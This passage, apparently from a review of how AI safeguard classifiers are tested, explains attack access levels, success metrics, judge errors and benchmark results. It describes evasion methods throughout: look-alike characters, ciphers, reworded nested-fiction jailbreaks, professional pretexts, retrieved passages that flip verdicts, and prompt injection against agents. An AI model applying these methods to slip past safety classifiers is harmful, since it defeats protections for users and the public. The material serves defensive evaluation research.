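Some attackers may not need to build a copy of the classifier. McKenzie and colleagues point out that companies often offer classifiers as standalone services, such as OpenAI's Moderation API, and that a closed classifier may be closely related to a model with public weights. OpenAI, for example, has an internal classifier related to gpt-oss-safeguard, whose weights are public. An attacker could search for attacks on the public model, but would still have to find out how similarly the two behave.

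McKenzie and colleagues advise developers not to expose their classifiers, or closely related models, in these ways. They also suggest training classifiers on proprietary data or starting from a base model that isn't public. This advice conflicts with the aim some of the same companies have of publishing safety tools that others can use and inspect.

#### Why more access cannot hurt

An attacker with the classifier's weights can compute the score of any text, and an attacker who knows the score and the threshold can work out the decision. Someone with white-box access can therefore run any attack designed for a lower level of access. If the permitted changes are the same and compute is not a constraint, the best white-box attack must do at least as well as the best attack that uses only scores, which must do at least as well as the best attack that uses only decisions.

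Knowing how a defence works can also help an attacker considerably. Nasr and colleagues tested MELON, a defence that tries to detect malicious instructions planted in material that an AI agent reads. They counted an attack as successful if the agent carried out the planted instruction despite MELON. Their automated search succeeded in 76% of cases without explicit knowledge of the defence, and in 95% with full knowledge of its design. MELON isn't a safeguard classifier of the kind discussed here, but the comparison shows how much a test can understate a weakness when the attacker is uninformed.

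The premise holds only for an attacker who uses the access well. Nasr and colleagues consider current gradient-based attacks on language models unreliable, because small changes in wording can change a model's behaviour greatly and unpredictably. They generally recommend methods that work directly on the text. A tester who has the weights but tries only gradient methods may do worse than one who has only scores, so a white-box test should also include the searches a black-box attacker would run.

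If a classifier survives a strong enough white-box test, that is good evidence that it would also withstand any attacker with less access, who could do no better with the same permitted changes. Surviving a black-box test gives no such assurance about an attacker who obtains the weights. A white-box test is useful even if the weights never leak, because it can reveal weaknesses that a black-box attacker would need far more time or luck to find.

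### What a successful or failed attack shows

A successful white-box attack on an open classifier shows that the classifier has a weakness at the tested threshold, but not that a closed deployment would fail. The closed classifier may have different weights, training data and policy, and the attacker can't repeat the white-box search on it. They must rely on the attack transferring from the open classifier, which is far from certain. Zhang and colleagues' attack for forcing refusals transferred from Llama Guard 3 to Llama Guard 2 in most cases but almost never to GPT-4o.

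A result from attacking an open classifier applies more directly when a company deploys the same classifier with the same threshold and policy. Text that passed the classifier in the test will then pass in deployment too, if the system feeds it to the classifier in the same form. The attacker still needs the main model to answer and any output classifier to pass the answer.

A failed white-box attack is harder to interpret. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) studies classifiers that detect intrusions in network traffic. It assumes white-box access while acknowledging that this is highly unrealistic for these systems, since outsiders can't even query them. It argues that a method that works under such harsh conditions would be even more valuable under realistic ones. That follows only if the attacks were strong. The study considers three standard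 gradient-based attacks, so a classifier that withstands all three could still fail against another kind of search.

The choice of search method can greatly change the result. *Claudini* (2026) compared methods in white-box tests of the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard on 40 harmful requests, allowing each method 30 tokens of added text and equal compute. The best of 33 existing methods got 47.5% of the requests past the classifier, while a new method got 80% past it. A tester who had tried only the existing methods might have concluded that the classifier could resist attacks on more than half of the requests, when in fact at least 32 of the 40 could evade it. A better search might find more.

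An attack's failure can be misleading because the search was weak, or because some defences make gradients uninformative without removing the evasions. Nasr and colleagues conclude that testing can never prove a defence robust. At best, testers try as hard as they can to break it and fail. That failure is stronger evidence of robustness if they tried many different methods and adapted them well to the classifier.

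### The objection from bans and query limits

Eykholt and colleagues argue that white-box threat models overestimate attackers because they isolate the model from the system around it. One of their examples is a published attack on a model that detects improper access to hospital records, which assumes that a doctor or nurse has white-box access to the model and knows all or part of the hospital's access logs. In the partial version, the attacker knows 30% of a week's logs, or about 24,700 access requests. Eykholt and colleagues estimate that a physician working all seven days would see about 140 requests in a week.

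They add that a member of the hospital's technical staff might have the necessary access, but could bypass the detection model entirely. In that case the hospital's main problem would be its internal security. For chatbots, the same argument implies that a white-box test can ignore the logging, access controls and account bans that would stop a real attacker.

Bans matter most to an attacker who has to search by querying the live system. Debenedetti and colleagues express the cost of such an attack as

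cost = Q_total × c₀ + Q_flagged × c_flagged.

Here Q_total is the number of queries and Q_flagged is the number the classifier flags. The base cost of each query, c₀, is usually very small. The additional cost of a flagged query, c_flagged, can be much larger because a flag may lead to throttling, suspension or a ban.

Debenedetti and colleagues tested several decision-based attacks on an image classifier and found that at least half of each attack's queries were flagged. The most efficient attack used a median of 328 queries, of which 244 were flagged. *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) gives the example of a website that suspends an account after about 5 to 10 flagged posts. At that rate, 244 flags would get roughly 25 to 50 accounts suspended.

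Attackers can reduce the number of flagged queries, but they usually have to make more queries overall. *Rewriting the Budget* notes that some stealthy attacks make millions of unflagged queries for every hundred flagged ones, which can also be expensive. Debenedetti and colleagues therefore recommend that researchers report both totals, so that readers can estimate the cost of an attack under a given system's rules.

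These obstacles have much less effect on an attacker who has downloaded the classifier or found a good substitute for it, because that attacker can search elsewhere and send only the finished texts to the live system. McKenzie and colleagues note that monitoring is less likely to catch this kind of attack. The objection is therefore weakest for classifiers with public weights, where white-box access is also most realistic.

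For closed classifiers, the main reply is that a test should measure the classifier's strength separately from that of the protections around it. Nasr and colleagues take this view, following a long-standing principle in security research of assuming that the attacker knows the system's design and has ample computing power. Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues (2026), in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, made this separation for the UK AI Security Institute. They attacked deployed classifiers from accounts exempt from bans, learning only whether each query was blocked or passed.

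Measuring the classifier separately from the rest of the system is useful because the same classifier can protect very different services. One company may ban users after a few flagged inputs, while another lets people use its chatbot without an account. If testers measured only the complete system, a weak classifier with strict bans could look as good as a strong classifier with no bans. The developer wouldn't know which part to improve, and another company that adopted the classifier without the bans could greatly overestimate its protection.

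Eykholt and colleagues are right that a classifier can be useful without withstanding every white-box attack. They argue that researchers and reviewers expect near-perfect defences inside the model and neglect defences that detect an attacker's preparations, which often look very different from normal use. Testing the classifier alone can't measure that protection. A developer who relies on bans or monitoring should test the whole system with those measures switched on, and report how many queries an attacker can make and how many flags they can trigger before losing access.

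## How success is counted

Suppose an attacker sends 100 disguised requests to a guarded chatbot. The classifier passes 80 of them, the main model answers 40 of those, and 16 of the answers are accurate and detailed enough to help someone do harm. Three studies of this attack could correctly report success rates of 80%, 40% and 16%, because each could count success at a different stage.

### Evasion, compliance and useful answers

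The three figures count different events:

1. **Evasion:** the classifier passes the text, which happens in 80% of attempts.
2. **Compliance:** the main model also answers, as it does for 50% of the texts that pass.
3. **A useful answer:** the answer is also accurate and detailed enough to matter, which is true of 40% of the answers.

The share of attempts that produce a useful answer is 0.80 × 0.50 × 0.40 = 0.16, or 16%. An output classifier adds a fourth rate to the product.

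Each rate after the first must be measured only on the attempts that passed the previous step. Suppose that, with the classifier switched off, the main model answered 60 of the 100 texts. Multiplying 80% by 60% would predict 48 answers from the guarded system, but it gives only 40 because the classifier blocks 20 texts that the main model would have answered. This is plausible because a disguise that confuses the classifier can also confuse the main model.

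Classifier developers need the evasion rate, which doesn't change when a different main model is put behind the classifier, but estimating real harm requires the rate of useful answers. Published studies differ in what they count as success. Kanwat's study of attacks on five classifiers measures only evasion. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, a 2026 audit of automatic grading, people label answers for compliance, so instructions that would fail in practice can still count as harmful. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), which covers an earlier generation of Anthropic's classifiers, tries to measure useful answers.

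The number of attempts also matters. "Attack success rate" sounds like a share of attacks, but Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that it is usually the share of harmful requests for which the attacker reached the goal, and some studies allow many tries per request. If each try succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K tries is

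1 − (1 − p)^K.

If each answer independently has a 1% chance of counting as a success, the chance that at least one of 392 answers succeeds is 98%. A published comparison of two jailbreak methods used 392 answers per request for one method and one answer per request for the other. The reported success rates were 89% and 31%, respectively, and Chouldechova and colleagues argue that nobody can conclude from them which method is better. They also sent 160 unmodified requests to an old model, Llama 2 7B Chat, 50 times each with very random output settings. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer counted as a success. The best specialised jailbreak in an earlier study of the same model had scored 88%, though with a somewhat different grader.

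An attacker who has found a text that passes the classifier can resend it until the main model complies. If each try had an independent 50% chance, at least one of five tries would succeed 97% of the time. Resending a blocked text doesn't help if the classifier always gives the same text the same score.

### Bypass rate and total miss rate

A bypass rate excludes harmful texts that the classifier misses even without an attack. GuardRebind, Kanwat's benchmark, uses 600 harmful and 600 harmless texts from public collections for each classifier (200 of each for gpt-oss-safeguard, which is accessed through a paid service). The benchmark tests each attack family, a group of attacks with the same structure, on each text in three different wordings and averages the results to get the bypass rate.

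Leaving out the ordinary misses isolates the effect of the attack. To find the share of all harmful texts that get through, they have to go back in. If m is the miss rate without an attack and b is the bypass rate, then

total miss rate under attack = m + (1 − m) × b.

For Qwen3Guard, this gives 0.107 + 0.893 × 0.934 = 0.941, or 94.1%. The formula assumes that texts the classifier missed at first still get through, which is reasonable because the attacker can send those texts unaltered.

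The table shows the formula's results for all five classifiers, using the strongest of 52 attack families against each. The false-positive rates are for the harmless texts without any attack.

| Classifier | Harmful texts flagged without attack | Missed without attack | Bypass rate | Missed under attack | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma 2B | 168 of 600 | 72.0% | 100% | 100% | 2.8% |
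| Shieldstral 3B | 300 of 600 | 50.0% | 99.2% | 99.6% | 6.7% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 113 of 200 | 43.5% | 100% | 100% | 12.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 374 of 600 | 37.7% | 100% | 100% | 15.8% |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 536 of 600 | 10.7% | 93.4% | 94.1% | 27.8% |

The attack raised ShieldGemma's total miss rate by 28 points and Qwen3Guard's by about 83, although their bypass rates differ by less than seven points. Qwen3Guard is far better at catching plain requests, but neither offers much protection against the strongest attack.

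The worse classifier can have the lower bypass rate. Suppose classifier A flags 90 of 100 harmful texts and an attack gets 45 of those 90 through, while classifier B flags only the 30 most blatant and the attack gets 9 of those through. B's bypass rate is 30% and A's is 50%, but under attack B misses 79 of the 100 texts and A misses 55.

Bypass rates are hard to compare partly because each classifier's rate covers a different set of texts. A tester can restrict the comparison to texts that every classifier flags, as Kanwat did with 290 texts when comparing retrained versions of Shieldstral. This makes the rates comparable but leaves out the texts that only the better classifiers catch. A study can report both the bypass rate and the total miss rate instead of choosing between them.

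Other counting rules can change the result just as much. Kanwat reports four main bypass rates for the original Shieldstral, from 70.9% to 100%. The same basic attack produced both the lowest and the highest. The 100% rate comes from 75 requests that had scored above 0.9, all from one collection, and the attack used one fixed wording. The 70.9% rate comes from 300 texts that had scored at least 0.5, taken from six collections, and the attack's wording was drawn from a pool.

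Some attacks made gpt-oss-safeguard return several verdicts on one text. Kanwat counted the text as flagged if any verdict was a violation, which is the rule least favourable to the attacker. If only the last verdict had counted, the bypass rates of two attack families would have risen from about 3% to between 87% and 91%. The right rule depends on how the software around the classifier handles a reply with several verdicts.

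### Thresholds and false alarms

GuardRebind uses a threshold of 0.5 for every classifier that gives a score. That looks even-handed, but a score of 0.5 from one classifier need not mean the same as 0.5 from another. From the top of the table to the bottom, the miss rate without an attack falls at every step and the false-positive rate rises at every step. Qwen3Guard catches the most harmful texts and also flags more than a quarter of the harmless ones. The table therefore can't show which classifier is best at telling harmful texts from harmless ones. (GuardRebind's harmless texts include some from collections built to provoke false alarms, so these rates would be too high for ordinary traffic.)

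A fairer comparison, as explained earlier, sets every classifier's threshold for the same false-positive rate. The tester can then compare miss rates with and without an attack. Sharma and colleagues used several limits at once. They tried many pairs of thresholds for their input and output classifiers and kept the pair that caught the most jailbreaks without exceeding any of three limits:

- a false-positive rate of 5% on single-turn WildChat queries;
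- an increase of 0.5 percentage points on multi-turn WildChat queries, compared with the unguarded system;
- an increase of 5 points on OR-Bench, a collection of harmless requests that models tend to refuse.

Classifiers set to block the same share of one collection of harmless texts may block different shares of another. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) set each adjustable safeguard to block 1% of 805 general instructions and found that this rate did not hold on other harmless collections. Figures from Cunningham and colleagues show a similar mismatch between two systems, both set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat. In their first week on production traffic, one refused 0.073% of queries and the other 0.038%. The systems guarded different Claude models, so differences in traffic may explain part of the gap.

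When the threshold changes, the tester should also run the attack again. If the search stopped as soon as a score fell below 0.5, many of the resulting texts will seem to fail at a threshold of 0.3, although a longer search might have got them through. In Kanwat's test of Shieldstral, 84% of attacked texts still passed at a threshold of 0.1, so an attacker aiming at 0.1 could achieve at least that rate.

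### How much a small sample can show

An attack that succeeds on 75 texts out of 75 doesn't have a proven success rate of 100%. The usual textbook interval for an observed share p̂ in a sample of n is

p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n).

This fails near 0% and 100%. When every attempt succeeds, the square root is zero, and the interval wrongly suggests complete certainty. Kanwat uses the Wilson interval for many of the results instead. It contains every true rate that is within 1.96 standard errors of the observed share, where the standard error comes from the candidate rate and not from p̂. With z = 1.96, its limits are

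[p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n).

The table compares the two methods on counts that occur in Kanwat's tests.

| Successes | Textbook 95% interval | Wilson 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 30 of 30 | 100–100% | 89–100% |
| 75 of 75 | 100–100% | 95–100% |
| 47 of 50 | 87–101% | 84–98% |
| 4 of 50 | 0–16% | 3–19% |

The two methods give nearly the same results in large samples unless the rate is very close to 0% or 100%. Sharma and colleagues use the textbook interval for tests on thousands of texts.

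False-positive rates in deployed systems are close to 0%, so measuring them takes many harmless texts. If a classifier flags none of n harmless texts, the upper limit of the 95% Wilson interval for its false-positive rate is about 3.84/(n + 3.84). A tester who wants that limit to be no higher than 0.05% needs nearly 7,700 harmless texts with none flagged. With only 300, the limit is about 1.3%, which is too high to support a claim about hundredths of a percent.

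These formulas treat every result as an independent draw. GuardRebind's three tries on each text aren't independent, because a text that is easy to disguise once is probably easy to disguise again. Treating 300 texts with three tries each as 900 independent results would make the interval too narrow. Kanwat therefore uses a bootstrap for these results, which repeatedly redraws the texts at random, and then the tries for each text, to measure how much the average varies.

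Neither method covers errors in grading, or the possibility that the chosen texts are unlike those that real attackers send.

### Choosing the best of many attacks

Researchers who try many attacks and report the highest success rate usually overstate that attack's true rate. Suppose 52 attacks all have a true bypass rate of 50% and a tester tries each on a separate sample of 50 texts. The highest observed rate would average about 66% by luck alone. The bias is smaller, but still present, when all the attacks are tested on the same texts, because their results then tend to rise and fall together.

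The bypass rates of 93.4% to 100% in the GuardRebind table are all maximums of this kind, and Kanwat notes that their intervals don't account for the choice. The attack that Kanwat settled on before the final tests avoids this bias. The version for Qwen3Guard had been revised, but on separate training texts. The attack's bypass rate was 73.6% on ShieldGemma, 81.7% on Qwen3Guard, 71.7% on both Shieldstral and gpt-oss-safeguard, and 100% on Llama Guard 3. This reverses the order of ShieldGemma and Qwen3Guard, but Qwen3Guard still lets fewer harmful texts through in total, about 84% against 93%.

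A gap of 26 points on ShieldGemma's 168 flagged texts is very unlikely to be due to chance. Some attacks work better against a particular classifier, and an attacker with a downloaded copy can find out which. For such an attacker, the right measure is therefore the strongest attack's success rate, provided it is estimated on fresh texts. The tester can choose the strongest attack using one half of the texts and measure its success rate on the other half.

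The same bias can make a defence look stronger than it is. When Cunningham and colleagues combined pairs of classifiers, they chose the weight of each classifier to minimise attack success on the test data itself. They found that equal weights did almost as well for their best pair, so the bias for that pair was probably small.

A tester can also combine the results of several attacks by taking the worst case for each text, counting a success if any of the attacks gets that text past the classifier. If one attack works only on texts 1 to 40 of a hundred and another only on texts 41 to 80, each has a success rate of 40%, but the worst-case rate is 80%. In Kanwat's tests of a retrained Shieldstral, the best single search got 47 of 50 texts through, and three searches together got 49.

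The worst-case success rate is a sensible measure for an attacker who can try everything and see what works. It overstates the success of someone who has one chance and must guess which attack to use. It also can't fall as the tester adds attacks, so two worst-case rates are comparable only if they come from similar attacks and a similar number of tries.

### Grading the answers

To count useful answers, testers need to grade them. There are often too many for people to read, so testers usually have a language model, known in the literature as a judge, grade them instead.

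*A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) set out a grading scheme that *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) still uses. The judge first decides whether the main model refused, and a refusal scores zero. Otherwise the judge rates how convincing and how specific the answer is, each from 1 to 5, and the scheme combines the two ratings into a score between 0 and 1. According to *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026), the scheme works this way because a model can appear to comply without giving any useful harmful information. The scheme can still inflate the count of successful attacks, because a convincing answer can be wrong and because the judge is instructed to give the higher rating when in doubt.

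Other judges use looser criteria. One of JailbreakRadar's three criteria is met if the answer provides any requested information or expresses willingness to do so. A promise to help, which is at most compliance, can therefore meet it.

#### Rubrics for each question

Sharma and colleagues use a more demanding method. A version of the model without safety training answers each harmful question, and a language model turns those answers into a rubric, a list of the key information they contain. The grader then counts how many rubric points appear in the answer an attacker obtained and compares the total with the average for the model without safety training.

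The bar for success varies even within Anthropic's work. Sharma and colleagues paid outside testers for answers that scored at least half as high as the unrestricted model's, and also reported results for answers with a similar level of detail. The choice of bar has a large effect. Of 113 reports that testers submitted, nine answered more than six of the ten questions at the 50% bar, but none answered more than five when a similar level of detail was required. Sharma and colleagues' automated tests required an answer to cover only a quarter of the topics, provided that at least two were harmful and a final check confirmed that the answer addressed the original question. Cunningham and colleagues used the 50% bar and in later rounds paid extra for answers that reached 75%.

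Attackers can also aim at the rubric instead of the classifier. Sharma and colleagues concluded that this is mainly what their testers did, through two tactics:

- Some reworded a harmful question as an innocent one, whose answer shared enough general science with the rubric to score well.
- Others obtained very long answers, which collected points through sheer volume.

For most of the programme, testers learned which of their answers had passed and could then try once more, which made it easier to work out what the grader rewarded. Sharma and colleagues believe that many high-scoring answers were much less helpful than the unrestricted model's, a conclusion that a company has an obvious interest in reaching about attacks on its own product. But they concede that the rubrics did not reliably separate harmless knowledge from practical help, which could produce errors in both directions.

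Using an unrestricted model's answers as the standard can also put the model's mistakes in the rubric, so that an attacker's answer earns a point for repeating one. A high score shows that an answer resembles the unrestricted model's answers, but only an expert or an experiment can show whether the instructions would work.

The timing of a block can also distort the count. On a fixed set of about 7,000 exchanges, Cunningham and colleagues treated an attack as stopped if the classifier flagged the answer at any point, even near the end, when a user reading the answer as it appeared would already have seen most of it. They acknowledge that this may make their attack success rates too low.

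#### When the judge is wrong

Let α be the true success rate, u the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and v the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. Chouldechova and colleagues show that the reported rate will average

u × α + v × (1 − α).

In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks on two systems both have a true success rate of 50%, and the judge is right 80% of the time on each, but the measured success rates are 46% and 60%. This happens if the judge counts 76% of real successes and 16% of failures as successes on the first system, and 90% and 30% on the second. Knowing the judge's overall accuracy isn't enough, so they recommend reporting its errors separately for each system and each attack.

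Repeated attempts make false successes much more likely, because the judge has more chances to err. A judge that mistakes one failure in 1,000 for a success would almost certainly record at least one false success in 10,000 independent attempts. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) allowed 10,000 attempts per request for Best-of-N, an attack that makes small random changes to a prompt and keeps sampling answers. In one of the paper's comparisons, Best-of-N had the highest reported success rate of any attack, but the lowest after a correction for false successes.

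The correction multiplies the reported rate by the judge's precision, the share of its recorded successes that people confirm. If the reported rate is 60% and people confirm half of the recorded successes, the corrected rate is 30%. The audit based its estimates on 6,642 human labels, covering five attacks on four open models. It also tested four other judges on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, and on average they did only slightly better than chance.

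People labelled only answers that an automatic judge had already called harmful, so the collection left out the many plain refusals that any judge would get right. The test therefore shows that judges are poor at separating real successes from answers that resemble them, but it doesn't show that they are wrong about half of all answers. For the same reason, the correction removes false successes without restoring real ones that the first judge missed.

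#### The ceiling on success

A success rate for useful answers also needs a baseline, because many attacks would fail even if nothing stood in their way. Sharma and colleagues took a random tenth of the queries from their testing programme and ran them on several versions of the system, using the 50% bar:

| System | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Model without safety training | about 16% |
| Model with safety training | about 14% |
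| With an input classifier added | 2% |
| With input and output classifiers | 0.5% |

Measured against all attempts, the full system stopped 99.5%. But about 84% would have failed without the safeguards, so it is more accurate to say that the safeguards cut the success rate from about 16% to 0.5%. The 16% may be low because testers had changed the meaning of the questions to get them past the safeguards.

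For a later test, the same researchers removed prompts that could not get a harmful answer from a model without safety training. The model with safety training but no classifiers then had an attack success rate of 86%. The attacks, the questions and the bar for success also differed, so removing those prompts doesn't account for the whole difference between 14% and 86%. To interpret either rate, readers still need to know which attempts the researchers left out.

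### What evasion costs the main model

Disguising a request to get it past the classifier may also make the main model worse at answering it. Cunningham and colleagues tested this for two evasive formats by having Claude Opus 4 answer GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult multiple-choice science questions, in each format. When allowed to reason before choosing an answer, the model scored 74.2% on the questions in their ordinary form, 32.3% in one evasive format and 49% in the other.

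The drop in accuracy understates the loss, because guessing among each question's four options would get about 25% right. Claude Opus 4 normally scored about 49 points above that level. With one format it scored only 7 points above, about 15% of its usual advantage, and with the other it scored 24 points above, about half.

Testing on GPQA is useful because its questions have known correct answers, so accuracy can be measured without a rubric or a judge. But it measures only part of what an attacker needs. A person following harmful instructions would usually need a long series of correct steps, so small losses in accuracy compound. If each of ten steps had an independent 90% chance of being right, the whole series would be right only about 35% of the time.

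Two formats are too few to establish the smallest loss of model ability that evasion requires. Cunningham and colleagues conclude from the difference between the two that attackers can probably find others that preserve more of the model's ability. An attacker who can choose will use the format that reduces ability the least, so the 49% matters more than the 32.3%. The loss may also be smaller for a newer main model that handles unusual formats better, in which case the rate of useful answers would rise even if the classifier passed exactly the same texts.

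## Tests with fixed prompt collections

Researchers most often evaluate a safeguard classifier by running it on a fixed collection of prompts and counting its errors. A good collection contains plainly harmful, disguised harmful and harmless prompts, each labeled by whether the classifier should flag it. The test doesn't require searching for attacks, and anyone who has the collection can repeat it. Developers usually report such results when they present a new classifier. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, for example, claims the best results on 8 of 14 public English benchmarks.

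### What stored prompts are good for

Fixed prompt collections are mainly useful for comparing classifiers. Every classifier judges the same texts, so differences in scores can't come from one classifier having easier prompts. In *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*, for example, Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026) used the same test software to run their own small Russian and English classifier and 34 others on 19 groups of benchmarks.

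They also compared speed. Their 0.6-billion-parameter classifier took a median of 14.3 milliseconds per text, compared with 153 for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard and 243 for an Nvidia classifier of about the same size. Such timings are comparable only within one run. The same small classifier took 32.75 milliseconds with different server settings.

Stored prompts also suit regression testing, or rerunning old tests after a change to see whether anything has got worse. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a production classifier that its developers update against new threats. They track its scores on six public benchmarks across updates and keep the test examples for each new threat out of the training data.

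A collection without enough harmless prompts can give a useless classifier a high score. On XSafety, one of the benchmarks that Oblakov and colleagues used, the three classifiers with the highest F1 scores, out of 35, each flagged at least 97% of the harmless prompts. Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026), in *Baszta*, give a similar warning about a Polish benchmark in which 97% of the texts involve crime. A program that gave every text the single label "crime" would have an F1 of 0.910 when all categories are pooled.

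### Altered spellings and familiar jailbreaks

In *On Guardrail Models' Robustness to Mutations and Adversarial Attacks* (2025), Bassani and Sanchez of the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested 13 safeguard classifiers and an ordinary language model, Mistral 7B, which they ran with two different sets of instructions. They started from 100 plainly harmful prompts and 100 harmless ones. They altered both groups of prompts with typing errors, disguised keywords and simple ciphers, and placed them inside jailbreak texts that others had published. They also rewrote the harmful prompts by hand in indirect language.

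Most of the classifiers did well on the original prompts and much worse on the altered ones. Llama Guard 3 8B, which at the time accounted for more than half of downloads of such classifiers from the Hugging Face model library, missed 1% of the original harmful prompts and 32% of the indirect versions. It missed 20% when each keyword contained one typing error and the attacker could choose the most effective of five kinds of error for each prompt. For 12 of the 15 classifiers, at least one of three ciphers hid every harmful prompt. This counts as evasion only if the main model can decode the cipher, which Bassani and Sanchez did not test.

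IBM's Granite Guardian classifiers seemed to be the exception because they missed almost nothing in most of these tests, but they did less well on the harmless prompts. The table compares one Granite Guardian model with Llama Guard 3 8B.

| Version of the prompts | Llama Guard 3 8B: harmful missed | Llama Guard 3 8B: harmless flagged | Granite Guardian 3 8B: harmful missed | Granite Guardian 3 8B: harmless flagged |
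|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 1% | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| Look-alike characters in keywords | 10% | 21% | 0% | 92% |
| 84 published jailbreak templates, average | 10% | 8% | 0% | 53% |
| Nested-fiction jailbreak, five settings | 15% | 0–45% | 0% | 92–100% |
| The same jailbreak, reworded | 68% | not tested | 29% | not tested |

(In the two nested-fiction rows, a harmful prompt counts as missed if any of the five settings got it through.)

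Granite Guardian flagged every harmful prompt written with look-alike characters, but it also flagged nearly every harmless prompt written that way. Bassani and Sanchez infer that it had learned to treat the characters themselves as unsafe. If the test had included only harmful prompts, the classifier would have appeared to recognize harmful content despite the altered characters.

Bassani and Sanchez reworded the nested-fiction jailbreak while keeping its logic. The share of harmful prompts that the four Granite Guardian models missed rose from at most 2% to between 29% and 98%. Google's ShieldGemma models, which the original wording had barely affected, missed at least 80% with the new wording. Bassani and Sanchez conclude that both families may have been trained on this attack or similar ones. Testing only the published wording would have made the models' defences look much more general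 than they were.

### Harmless passages around the question

A classifier's verdict can also change when nobody is trying to change it. Many chatbots look up documents related to a user's question and add them to the prompt, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). She, Peterson and colleagues (2025), in *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?*, tested how this affects five classifiers: Llama Guard 2, 3 and 4, and OpenAI's two general gpt-oss models with instructions to act as classifiers. They took 6,795 harmful queries from seven benchmarks and had each classifier judge every query twice, once alone and once with five passages from Wikipedia. Their measure was the flip rate:

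flip rate = queries whose verdict changed / all queries.

The flip rate averaged 10.9% and ranged from about 3% to 24%, with Llama Guard 4 the highest. On average, 72% of the flips turned a right verdict into a wrong one, though a flip can also correct a mistake.

Because all these queries were harmful, the change in the miss rate equals the flip rate multiplied by the difference between the share of flips for the worse and the share for the better. About 90% of Llama Guard 4's flips were for the worse, so its miss rate rose by roughly 0.24 × (0.90 − 0.10), or 19 percentage points. The average rise across the five was 7.3 points.

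She and colleagues then repeated the test with 1,569 harmless queries that models tend to refuse, taken from two benchmarks. About 14% of verdicts flipped, but two thirds of these flips were corrections, so the false-positive rate fell. The passages seem to push verdicts towards "safe" whatever the query, which has much the same effect as raising the threshold. She and colleagues suggest that the classifiers may associate encyclopaedic text with safe content or default to "safe" when the input is complicated.

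Length doesn't seem to be the main cause of the flips, since a single passage produced most of them and using ten added few. Random passages also caused flips, though for three of the five classifiers they caused fewer than relevant passages did. Two remedies helped only a little. Making the larger gpt-oss model reason for longer lowered its flip rate by about half a percentage point. Telling the classifiers to ignore retrieved documents reduced flips for three of the five, but for four of the five a larger share of the remaining flips were for the worse.

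A developer could avoid the problem by giving the classifier only the user's own question, but would then need another check for harmful instructions planted in documents.

The classifiers had the same weakness when they judged outputs. Adding the passages to the question changed, on average, 8.4% of their verdicts on answers from eight language models. The answers had no labels, so She and colleagues checked 150 of the changed verdicts by hand and found that 64% had changed for the worse.

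This study uses a fixed collection to its best advantage. The two versions of each query differ only in the added passages, so the passages must cause any consistent change. However, the study covers only one collection of documents and five classifiers, three of them from one family, so the 10.9% average is weak evidence about classifiers of other designs.

### A large fall on new prompts

Young tested a different change, from public prompts to new ones. The test ran ten classifiers on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 that Young wrote for the study. Many of the new prompts presented a request as research or routine business, without openly harmful words. Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest overall accuracy, with verdicts that matched the label on 85.3% of prompts. Its accuracy was 91.0% on the public prompts and 33.8% on the new ones. Young's explanation is that the classifier was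 overfitted to public benchmarks, perhaps because its training data included them.

Part of the fall occurs simply because the new set has a smaller share of harmless prompts. About 38% of the public prompts were harmless, against 7% of the new ones (10 of 145). A program that passed every prompt would therefore score 38% on the public set and 7% on the new set, an apparent loss of 31 points.

Young's totals are enough to estimate accuracy on the harmful prompts alone. The last two columns of the table give ranges because Young doesn't separately report each classifier's results on the ten harmless new prompts.

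| Classifier | All public prompts | All new prompts | Harmful public prompts | Harmful new prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 82–83% | 43–50% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

(Young's counts for the separate sources add up to 100 more harmless prompts than the stated total. The calculation uses the total, which agrees with the reported accuracies.)

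Llama Guard 3 8B caught about a fifth of the harmful prompts in both sets, so nearly all of its apparent 26-point loss comes from the sets' different mixes of harmful and harmless prompts. The mix does not explain Qwen3Guard's loss, which is still between 53 and 62 points on harmful prompts alone.

### Why the new prompts were harder to catch

The size of the new set can't explain a fall that large, since Young puts the margin of error for 145 prompts at 8.2 points either way. But that margin makes the order of the better classifiers on the new set uncertain, and most of the categories contain only ten prompts. The margin also doesn't account for a possible bias, which Young acknowledges, towards styles of attack that seemed likely to succeed.

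The labels are a more serious problem. Young's examples of the new prompts include a shopper who asks to return an item late because of a death in the family, and a question about which household chemicals nobody should mix. Both come from categories in which Young counts a miss nearly every time a classifier passes a prompt. Few safety policies forbid either, so passing them is usually correct. The close agreement among the people who labelled the new prompts shows that they applied the same standard, but it may not be the one the classifiers were trained to enforce.

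Other new prompts do ask for help with intrusion or fraud under a professional pretext. These are probably harder to recognise than the blunt requests in many public collections, even for a classifier trained on neither. The ten classifiers had an overall error rate of 96.8% on the 28 prompts with a business pretext.

Contamination, or training on the benchmark, remains possible, though Young concedes that the results cannot prove it. Outsiders can't check Qwen3Guard's training data directly because it is in-house, according to a comparison of classifiers in *TRACE* (2026), which also lists Llama Guard 4's training data as in-house.

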